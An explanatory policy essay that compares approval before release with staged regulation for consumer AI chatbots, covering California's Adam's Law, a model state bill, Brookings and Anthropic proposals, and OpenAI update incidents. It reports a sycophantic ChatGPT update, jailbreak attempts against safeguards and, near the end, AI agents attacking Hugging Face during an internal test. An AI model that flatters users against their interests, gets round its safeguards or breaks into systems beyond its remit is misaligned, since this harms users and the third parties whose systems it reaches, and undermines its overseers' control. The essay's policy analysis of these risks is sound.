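# Consumer AI chatbots: approval before release or regulation in stages

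## What testing a chatbot before release means

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI product open to the general public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, or Character.AI. Companies have mostly decided for themselves when a chatbot is ready for release. Governments are now considering whether anyone else should have to be satisfied before the public can use it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before each ChatGPT update in the spring of 2025: automated tests of skills and personality, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial on a small number of users. Only some of the safety tests could block a launch, and those mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI alone weighed the other results and decided whether to release the update. The policy dispute is over whether outsiders should take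 part in that decision, and whether they should be able to block a release.

### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers (the weights) set during training. The most capable general models are called frontier models, and even a plain chat window may run on one. Users always interact with the model through other software.

The company adds written instructions, called the system prompt, that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these instructions supply current information and encourage certain behavior, and that the company updates them periodically. The updates do not apply to outside developers who connect to the model directly. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, the one used in some chats with web search turned off.

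A chatbot's safeguards, which are the filters, refusal rules and other measures that limit what it will do, can matter as much as its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security specialists, and described the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, among other things, and pass them to a less capable model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. A regulator who tested only the underlying model would miss the difference between the two products. Anthropic also said at launch that it would keep refining the safeguards, and it adjusted them with the next version in September, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

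A chatbot's memory carries material from past conversations into new ones, so two people who type the same words may get different answers. The interface determines whether users type or speak, whether the chatbot can act in other apps, and whether it can start a conversation. On October 28, 2026, OpenAI began letting its always-on agents, which it calls dots, send unprompted text messages to some US subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

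### A product that keeps changing

The same release notes have twelve entries for November 2026, on nine days. They range from faster dictation to a wallet that lets an agent pay for a hotel once the user approves. Many of these features reach some subscription plans and countries before others, so what ChatGPT can do on a given day depends partly on the user's plan and country.

The model also changes, though much less often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the company's other notices show at least seven changes between January and October 2026 to the fast model behind everyday ChatGPT conversations or to its instructions. Four of those changes left the model's name the same, including one on January 22 that was only a new system prompt, meant to make the personality more conversational. In the same month, OpenAI accidentally lowered a reasoning setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a separate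 model that takes longer over its answers, and did not restore it until February 4. Two different models can also share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for chat while an older GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in use in the company's work and coding tools.

An update can change a chatbot's behavior a great deal even if the model's name stays the same. OpenAI tested its default GPT-5 model on deliberately difficult conversations about mental health before and after an update on October 3, 2025, and the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 out of 1. A certificate issued for the August version would have covered a much worse chatbot than the one people were using that autumn. But a rule requiring a new test before every update would have delayed this improvement.

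Testing changes one at a time does not show how they will work together. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then offered in ChatGPT, by combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that the combination may have made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or safety.

So anyone drafting a testing rule has to decide which changes require a new test. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on September 10, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, roughly those people use as a friend, partner or confidant, and its duties apply to both new and "substantially modified" chatbots. The text reproduced by CalMatters (2026) defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance. The October 2025 update would presumably count,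 but it is unclear whether a new paragraph in the system prompt would.

### The range of possible rules

The options run from nothing at all to a prohibition. In rough order of strictness:

1. No special rule. The company answers only to general law, as in a state that has passed no chatbot statute.
2. Liability after harm. The company launches when it likes and pays if a court holds it responsible for an injury. Adam's Law, for instance, lets a child whom a violation has actually harmed sue the operator.
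3. Disclosure. An earlier California law, SB 243 of 2025, obliges operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and to remind them to take breaks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes it.
4. The company's own risk assessment. From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires operators to document their evaluation of harms to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot.
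5. Independent audit. Under the same law, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the operator must examine any companion chatbot that first appears after January 1, 2029 before the public gets it. Chatbots already on the market need an audit by that date.
6. Notice to government with a waiting period. The company tells an agency what it is about to release and holds off for a set time. OpenAI did something close to this voluntarily in 2026, when it previewed GPT-5.6 to the US government and, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners.
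7. Approval before release. The company may not offer the product until a public authority or its appointed tester has cleared it, which is the approach of a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.
8. A ban for some users. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would prohibit AI companions for minors. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

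The order is only rough. A ban for minors does not change the rules for adults, and a company may worry more about a large damages award than about an audit. One statute can also combine several of these rules, as Adam's Law does.

American legislators have so far mostly proposed milder rules. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), produced for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists 98 chatbot-specific bills in 34 states. Their earlier overview, *Common Chatbot Provisions February 2026* (2026), sorts the usual provisions into six groups, from transparency to liability, and none of the six is approval before release.

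### Requiring a test and requiring a pass

"Pre-deployment testing" can mean a company's own assessment, an outside audit, a government trial during a waiting period, or an examination that the product must pass. Official terms do little to clarify which is meant. The tracker's category for testing requirements includes tests before or after deployment. "Third-party assessment", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), covers outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify, which are different jobs. An auditor under Adam's Law reports on whether the operator has set up and followed the required policies. The report must describe the tests of the operator's protective measures, but the auditor need not test how the chatbot talks to a distressed fifteen-year-old.

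The law does not require an official to approve a chatbot before launch, even after a bad result. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office, lists risk assessments before release among the law's main requirements, and the operator must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. For the audit, the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The operator then has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary and 90 days to post a shorter one online.

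In OpenAI's August 2026 update, a poor test result did not by itself prevent a release. The company tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI published the result and released the model on the same day, explaining that a live trial had shown no rise in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

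That is a defensible reason, since the simulated users were designed to be adversarial and the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It is still a little worrying, because OpenAI also had a live trial that looked good in April 2025. That trial measured what users liked, which is a weaker check than counting undesirable responses. Users liked the sycophantic update, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and the company sided with the users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, patched the system prompt on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, but it still decided whether a particular result was bad enough to block one. An approval rule would give that decision to somebody else.

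### Staged release and staged regulation

A developer can choose to release a product in stages, first to a few users and then to more, without a law requiring it. Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model to a limited group of security partners in April 2026, and offered a model of that class to the general public in June, when it judged its safeguards strong enough.

Under staged regulation, legislatures and agencies begin with disclosure, monitoring or limited duties and make the rules stricter when set evidence or thresholds are reached. California comes fairly close. Its 2025 law requires disclosure and crisis protocols, risk assessments begin in 2027, and the first audits are due by 2029. But those steps depend on dates and new votes, whereas a fully staged scheme would specify the triggers in advance.

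Under staged regulation, a company may launch to everybody on the first day, so the system depends heavily on post-release monitoring, which means collecting evidence of harm from real use, and on recall, which means withdrawing a product until its maker has fixed it. Companies already do both voluntarily. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

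### Catastrophic and social risks

People who argue about testing chatbots often have different harms in mind. Catastrophic risks include large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Social risks include suicide and self-harm, emotional dependence, delusions that a chatbot encourages, and harm to children's development.

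These harms come about in different ways. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will deliberately try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. A lonely teenager, by contrast, may be harmed by ordinary conversation, perhaps over months, without ever trying to get around the safeguards.

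Tests for catastrophic risks measure the most a model can do, while tests for social risks measure how it usually behaves. A regulator can learn very little about one kind of risk from a good result on tests for the other. In August 2026 OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound. It ran the mental health tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because that is how most people use the model. It also ran its tests for disallowed content without the product's outer safeguards, so those scores reflect the model more than the finished chatbot.

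One product can pose both catastrophic and social risks, because a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software can also keep someone company. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for both cyber and biological capability, and the same model answers everyday chats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" cyber level, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The same document includes results for users under 18 on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. However, a companion app on a small model may pose social risks and hardly any catastrophic ones.

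Governments have tended to address the two classes separately. State chatbot bills focus on children, companionship and mental health, while the US executive order of June 2026 applies to models based on their cyber abilities. ChatGPT can fall under both kinds of rule.

### The three positions

Supporters of approval before release want an independent tester to clear a chatbot before the public can use it. They argue that a company with a financial stake in a launch should not be the only judge of its safety.

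Supporters of staged regulation would let companies release chatbots subject to disclosure and monitoring requirements, then tighten the rules as evidence of harm emerges. They doubt that tests before release can predict much of what happens in real use, and they also consider the benefits users miss while a product is delayed.

A third camp rejects government approval and would rely on voluntary testing and lawsuits against companies whose products do harm. They fear that an office with the power to refuse a release would delay useful products and give officials too much say over what people may use.

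## The case for approval before release

The case for approval is about who should bear the burden of proof. In most places a company may offer a chatbot to everyone until somebody shows that it does harm, and by then millions of people may be using it. Supporters of approval want the company to show first that the product is safe enough, and an outsider to judge the evidence. Supporters who worry mainly about social risks propose different rules from those who worry about catastrophic ones.

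### The comparison with drugs

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for chatbots to be tested before release, "like drugs". The tests would check for increased suicidal ideation, worsening mental disorders, escalation of acute crises and other known harms. The declaration does not specify who would run the tests or whether a bad result would stop a launch. Its signatories endorsed only the spirit of its principles.

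That looseness may have helped to attract endorsers, who include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American Federation of Teachers. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on February 19 and 20 with a margin of error of 4.7 points, found that 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety testing before deployment, similar to how drugs are tested. This is the campaign's own poll, though, and the wording that the institute reports mentions no delay and no consequence for a chatbot that fails. The poll is decent evidence that testing is popular, but it gives little reason to think voters would wait six months for a new version of ChatGPT.

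Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, has made the comparison for years. According to MIT News, he told TIME that potentially dangerous AI products should need approval before launch from experts at an AI version of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he said that nobody has to worry about a drug company releasing a harmful drug too early, "because the FDA won't allow them to release anything until it's safe enough."

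This view of drug approval is too optimistic. The FDA sometimes has to withdraw medicines it has approved, and it often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will keep studying it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the Harvard researchers Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

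According to TechCrunch, Tegmark says openly that child safety is the issue most likely to lead to a testing requirement, which could then expand to cover broader AI risks. People who oppose approval for frontier models therefore have some reason to pay attention to bills about children's chatbots.

A better argument from medicine is that requiring approval gets information out of companies. *FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describes approval before release as potentially the most powerful stage at which a regulator can step in. The institute values the FDA model as much for the information it obtains as for the products it keeps off the market. Carpenter and Ezell explain how approval produces this information. An agency that can refuse a product can also dictate which tests it wants to see, because the company needs the results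 to get approval. The company tests more than it otherwise would, since the agency's standard for a launch is probably higher than the company's own. A company that plans to release more products also has a strong reason to be honest with the agency, which will judge those products too.

That last incentive should be strong for chatbot companies. A drug company may bring a few new molecules to the FDA in a decade, while OpenAI has been changing its everyday ChatGPT model every month or two.

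### Companion chatbots as a public health problem

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) makes the fullest case for requiring approval of companion chatbots before release. She describes three layers of harm. The first is a lack of guardrails, which has let some chatbots encourage users to hurt themselves, engage minors in sexual role-play or feed delusions. The second is a business model that depends on engagement, which gives companies a reason to build bots that seem human, flatter their users and plead with them not to leave. The third is the loss of social skills, because children learn from disagreement and embarrassment with other children, which they don't get from a bot that is always available and reassuring.

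Bernstein treats these harms as documented, although researchers still disagree about how common they are and what causes them. She finds that most legislation deals only with the first layer.

More than 1,000 mental health professionals have asked in an open letter for measures including independent safety testing before companion products are deployed at scale. The researcher Mandy McLean (2026) presented the letter in her *Written Testimony* to the Oregon legislature and argued that perfect guardrails would not be enough. She worries most about what happens to children when the products work as their designers intended.

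Existing medical rules mostly do not cover companion chatbots. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its makers intend it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, so a companion app sold as entertainment is not covered, however strongly it affects people. Bernstein proposes that regulators consider a product's effect on health, whatever its maker intended. Before launching a new companion bot, a company would have to show that the bot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

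An evaluator could probably test the guardrails in a few weeks, but testing for displacement would take much longer. Bernstein herself writes that the full consequences may not be visible for years, and no trial of acceptable length could show whether a fourteen-year-old user will have fewer friends at seventeen. A regulator who applied the displacement requirement literally would approve nothing, so in practice the regulator would have to accept a substitute measure, such as hours of use per day. Drug regulators do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by tumor growth instead of patient survival, and specialists still argue about whether they should.

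In an earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), Bernstein put the usual time to market at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. A chatbot delayed for close to that long would be obsolete before release, so the comparison with the FDA has to rest on its power to reject products, not its timetable.

Bernstein does not expect companies to solve the problem themselves. She argues that if a company makes its chatbot less flattering and easier to leave, it will lose users to rivals that do not. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. She cites cars, which manufacturers did not make safer until the law required it.

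OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 only partly fits this account. The company released what users liked, but it began withdrawing the update within days without being ordered to, so commercial pressure can also push companies to undo such releases.

### Bans as recalls

An approval rule does not affect products already on the market, so Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool for companion bots and approval the baseline for future ones. Carmakers and device makers start most recalls themselves, she notes, because they know an agency could force them to. No US agency has that power over companion bots. She would give it to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, and would require companies to report harm and changes in how people use their bots. A recall would be simpler than for most goods because a company can disable a feature remotely, as carmakers already do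 with software faults.

Her most original claim is that the proposed bans on companion bots for minors are recalls. In her view, a bill like the GUARD Act takes an unsafe product away from one group of users until its maker redesigns it, and does not affect travel assistants or customer service bots. She adds that a refusal need not be final. The FDA sends back more than a third of drug applications with a list of deficiencies, and most applicants who resubmit eventually get approval.

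The analogy with cars is useful, but it doesn't fit how a banned product returns to the market. A carmaker that fixes its brakes can go on selling cars. Under the bans Bernstein describes, a bot may return to minors once it no longer simulates a human relationship, and by then it is no longer a companion. A company that could prove its companion safe for fifteen-year-olds would have nowhere to submit the proof. Bernstein's own proposal includes an agency that would examine redesigned products, which makes it more lenient than the bills she defends.

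She also answers two practical objections. If companies move abroad, Apple and Google can remove their apps from American stores, and payment processors can refuse to serve them. If teenagers lie about their age, the law can still require companies to exclude minors by default. She grants that neither measure would work perfectly, but she aims to change the incentives of most companies that want American customers.

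### A model bill, step by step

In July 2026 the drug comparison became a draft law that any state could adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*. Despite its name, it is not limited to children's products. It covers any conversational AI system offered to the general public, or to an audience that is likely to include minors. That takes in ChatGPT and, read literally, a phone company's customer service bot. It would work like this:

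1. The law takes effect on the January 1 after enactment. Within 180 days, a state agency holds a formal rulemaking and publishes evaluation standards, with advice from child-development experts, AI safety researchers and clinicians who treat adolescents. It reviews the standards at least once a year.
2. The standards cover at least five categories of harm to minors: mental health harms, including emotional dependency and grooming; physical harm to the user or others; misuse of children's data; design unsuited to their age; and financial exploitation.
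3. The agency keeps a list of at least five qualified evaluators with no financial ties to the operators they examine, and assigns one to each operator. The operator cannot choose, and nobody may evaluate the same operator for more than two cycles in a row.
4. The operator pays a fee, scaled to its size, into a state fund, and the fund pays the evaluator.
5. The evaluator tries to break the chatbot's safeguards, tests it with simulated minors of different ages and holds long conversations with it. These tests are separate from any that the company runs.
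6. The operator may not release the chatbot unless the evaluator certifies that its design and safeguards meet the standards. The evaluation report becomes public.
7. Any substantive change requires a new evaluation, and so does the passing of 12 months.

The third and fourth steps are the best part of the draft. An auditor whom the client picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, and these steps remove most of that reason. The testing is also more direct than the audit under California's Adam's Law, because someone has to spend hours talking to the chatbot as a troubled teenager might.

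The timetable is less well drafted. Chatbots already on sale must be evaluated within three months, by about the end of March, but the agency has until about the end of June to publish the standards. (The clause on effective dates refers to transition periods in Section 5(h), which does not exist. The three months are in Section 3(h).) The problem is worse for new chatbots, which from January 1 need a certificate that they meet the standards. If the agency takes its full 180 days to publish them, no new chatbot could lawfully launch in that state for half a year. The draft also sets no deadline for the evaluator and provides no appeal against a refusal. A legislature could fix all of this, though the evaluator's deadline and the appeal would take some thought.

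A certificate does not protect the company from lawsuits. Under the Future of Life Institute's draft, an operator or developer is liable for any actual injury its chatbot causes a user, even if it took all reasonable care and no safer design was available. Civil penalties start at $7,500 for a negligent violation, though each state may change that figure. A structural violation is counted separately for each minor it affects, so a negligent one that affected 10,000 minors would cost at least $75 million.

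### A harmful update and a same-day fix

Suppose a company releases a certified update on Monday. On Thursday its monitoring shows that, late in long conversations, the chatbot has begun to encourage self-harm when teenagers talk about hurting themselves. By the afternoon the engineers have a new filter that stops this behavior and want to switch it on that evening.

The Future of Life Institute's draft counts changes to "safety filters or guardrails" as substantive, along with changes to model weights, content policies, data practices and the setting in which the chatbot operates. A new filter therefore requires a new independent evaluation, and no clause exempts urgent repairs. It is less clear whether the company must wait for the result. The draft requires the evaluation "upon" a substantive change, which could mean before the change or promptly after it. But it also bars the release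 of any covered chatbot that has not passed, which includes a chatbot whose new filter has not yet been evaluated.

Waiting is dangerous too. The company owes minors a duty of reasonable care, which includes maintaining safeguards in proportion to the risk, and it remains liable for every injury in the meantime. Going back to last week's version may not solve the problem, even though that version once had a certificate, because doing so is still a change to the model weights and the draft does not specify whether an old certificate becomes valid again.

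A cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to take the chatbot offline for everybody, because nothing in the draft forbids that. A bolder lawyer would tell it to switch on the filter, call the evaluator the same evening, and rely on the instruction that courts should read the law liberally "to provide maximal protection to minors". That argument might well succeed, but a child safety law should not make a company take a legal risk to protect a child. OpenAI would have faced the same problem when it repaired its sycophantic update. Under this draft, withdrawing the update would have needed a new evaluation, and arguably so would the earlier change to the system prompt.

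The rule could easily include an exception that lets an operator immediately make a change that only restricts the chatbot, provided that it tells the evaluator the same day and submits to an evaluation within, say, two weeks. Deciding what counts as a restriction is harder, because a fix that protects one user may hurt another. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with companion bots have reacted with great distress when a new version changed the bot's personality.

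### Harms that withdrawal cannot undo

In that example, taking the chatbot offline at least prevents further injuries. For catastrophic risks, withdrawal may achieve much less. If someone has used a model to make a dangerous virus, shutting down the model does not contain the virus. Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot shut down the copies. This is the main reason for wanting a decision before release, and it holds even if recalls work well for ordinary products.

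Anthropic, one of the companies that such a rule would bind, has accepted much of the argument. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models would have to go through technical testing and auditing, and the government could have their release "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards.

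Amodei had earlier argued for transparency rules alone. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now supports a power to block releases because he thinks there is enough evidence for it, which is roughly how advocates of staged regulation say stricter rules should be adopted.

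The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see their unredacted risk reports, have access to their most capable models, and publish a review.

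A government agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

This power to block falls short of approval before release. A developer would not need a license for each model. Risk reports would come out at least every six months and the evaluator would review the latest one, so the public could get a new model before any outsider had reviewed it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, needs the FAA's certificate before a new design can carry paying passengers. Anthropic's framework, which is more cautious than the essay, also offers legislators several ways to restrain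 the agency. For example, the agency might have to go to court for every remedy, or lose the right to act on its own assessment of the risk. Legislators could also start with something milder and revisit the choice later.

Even so, the proposal went further than the one OpenAI had published eight days before. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The proposal also went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The high thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small competitors, but a start-up would still come under the rules just as it was becoming a serious rival.

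When US officials restricted Anthropic's newest models, the company objected that the power to block a model should run through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The company also does not want a federal law on catastrophic risk to displace state rules on other subjects. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, names child safety as an area that Congress should leave to the states.

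Some academics would go further than Anthropic. Carpenter and Ezell list several proposals for FDA-style licensing, including 2024 papers by Malgieri and Pasquale and by Allen and colleagues. Depending on the proposal, the license would cover developing a model, deploying it or running a large data center. In 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus told Congress that he wanted an FDA-like regime to weigh the risks and benefits of AI systems before large-scale deployment.

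### Whether drug-style approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone could simply copy the FDA's method, though neither is hostile to the agency, and Carpenter has written a history of it. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step. For drugs, this system depends on conditions that have held for so long that people rarely notice them.

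Drug approval depends partly on everybody knowing what the product is. The tablet a patient swallows contains the same molecule that the company tested. But a frontier model's developer or a customer can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it do new things, and either step can change the risks. This makes it hard to decide when a modified model has become a new product. It also makes evidence hard to pool, because a report of harm from one version may reveal little about another. The Future of Life Institute would treat almost every modified model as a new product, and the same-day fix shows the drawback of this approach.

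The other condition is that regulators know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so drug companies measure liver damage, and decades of research let them estimate how often it will occur and what it will lead to. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI is harder to assess, because experts cannot give a probability for some possible disasters and nobody has yet thought of others. Testers mostly look for dangers they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell cite the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

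These objections apply unevenly. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can define that harm in advance and count how often it occurs in simulated conversations. The problem of unknown harms is therefore a weak objection to the first of Bernstein's three layers and a stronger one to the third. The problem of defining the product is at least as serious for a consumer chatbot as for the model inside it, because the company can also change the chatbot's instructions, filters and memory.

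Supporters of approval have their best reason for requiring a decision before release in catastrophic harm, because it cannot be undone, but tests for that harm are the least like drug trials. Tests for everyday harm to users are better, but there is less need to decide in advance because a company can change or withdraw a chatbot within hours. Some need remains, because withdrawing a chatbot cannot undo harm such as a teenager's death.

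Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, noting that the FDA's power to block drugs before sale took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after crises and better science, and proof of effectiveness was not required until 1962. Regulators could learn from lighter rules for AI in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell also see a risk in waiting, because the first severe disaster might create conditions that are hard to escape.

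### Danger before release

An approval rule that applies at release also relies on the model being harmless until then. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. A rule that only stopped OpenAI from releasing the agents to the public would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing.

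The agents may even have been more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the guardrails in its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the agents did their damage because they lacked protections that ordinary customers' products have. But this is OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards, and it covers detecting the attack, not stopping it.

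In 2023, an interviewer pointed out to Tegmark that an AI system must already exist before it can be tested. He replied that biologists face the same difficulty, and that governments therefore regulate dangerous research inside the laboratory, according to Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. When the interviewer objected that laboratories still leak, he said that this called for stronger rules. The Pro-Human AI Declaration likewise asks for review before the development of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, or for operating the data center where it takes place.

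Anthropic's framework is more modest. Risk reports would also cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it has released, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified as a critical safety incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and lawyers could dispute whether the attack met the other definitions.

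METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in incidents like the Hugging Face attack, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That access would help with the next incident, but someone would still have to contain the tests. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, and an approval law would require more evaluations of dangerous abilities, some of them on models with their safeguards removed. Anthropic would therefore require outside evaluators to secure such models in proportion to the damage a breach could do. The Safe AI for Kids Act has no comparable rule. Most companion bots would hardly need one, but evaluators would also test ChatGPT under the act.

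## The case for rules that tighten as evidence accumulates

Supporters of staged regulation doubt that anyone can yet design a good approval test for chatbots. Researchers do not know how often chatbots harm people or which laboratory results predict harm, so a legislature that set a pass mark today would mostly be guessing. Supporters would still regulate now, starting with duties that produce the missing evidence and specifying in advance the conditions that would trigger stricter ones.

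In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and asked three senior scholars for advice on guardrails. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sets out an influential version of this view, which it calls "trust but verify". It endorses no particular bill and is about frontier models, not companionship, but most of its tools would also work for a consumer chatbot.

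Supporters of staged regulation start from what an international panel of experts has called the "evidence dilemma". A government may impose useless rules if it acts early, or be unprepared if it waits. Staged regulation is meant to avoid both problems. The first rules would help the government learn how large the danger is, and would have imposed little burden if it turns out to be small.

### One possible sequence

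Bommasani and colleagues describe most of the parts of such a system without arranging them in a fixed order. For a consumer chatbot, the sequence might run as follows (the numbers are only examples):

1. Disclosure. Every consumer chatbot starts here. The company publishes the risks it tested for, the results, its safeguards, and roughly how many people use the product and for what. The next step applies when the chatbot reaches a million monthly users in the country, or as soon as the company offers it to minors.
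2. Incident reporting. Within 15 days, the company must tell an agency about any event on a short list, such as a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. Users, parents and doctors may also report. An audit follows if the agency confirms ten similar cases within six months, or if the company's own tests show that a new version does significantly worse on a listed harm.
3. Independent audit. An outside body that the company did not choose examines conversation records with the names removed, runs its own tests and publishes its findings. If it confirms a serious defect, the company has 60 days to fix it. The last step applies if the auditor finds that the repair has failed.
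4. Power to block. The agency may stop the company from releasing new versions, or order a recall of the feature at fault, until the auditor confirms a repair. After a year without further findings, the product returns to the second step.

Under these rules, the August 2026 self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered an audit, but OpenAI could still have released the model that day.

It is hard to decide what should trigger stricter rules. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its impact on the public. They advise legislators to choose the kind that fits the rule's purpose, and warn against relying on company size because a small firm can build a very influential model. The number of users is a sensible measure of social impact, and the European Union already applies stricter rules to online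 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. But regulators cannot know this number until after release, so they cannot use it to decide which rules apply at launch.

Incident counts can understate or overstate the harm a chatbot causes. Many people do not file reports even where the law requires them, as it does for some reactions to vaccines. But among 50 million users of a chatbot, several thousand might die by suicide in an ordinary year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A trigger for tighter rules should therefore count what the chatbot did, which an investigator can read in the transcript, not what later happened to the user. A company that searches hard for incidents will also find more of them than a careless one, so a high count should lead to an investigation before any penalty.

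Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable events and widening it as the agency learns. They also suggest that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. That exemption seems a mistake, because the main reason to collect incident reports is that tests miss things. A legislature should reward testing in some other way.

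### Harms that appear only in use

On social risks, supporters build on the difficulty with Bernstein's displacement requirement. A test before release cannot detect effects that take years or that depend on millions of people using chatbots at once, so supporters would look for them in real use. Incident reporting can catch even harms that nobody thought to list, because the law can define an incident by the injury, whatever the cause.

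Outsiders currently see little of this. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score for information on the effects of their models in use was 15%, the lowest of any area.

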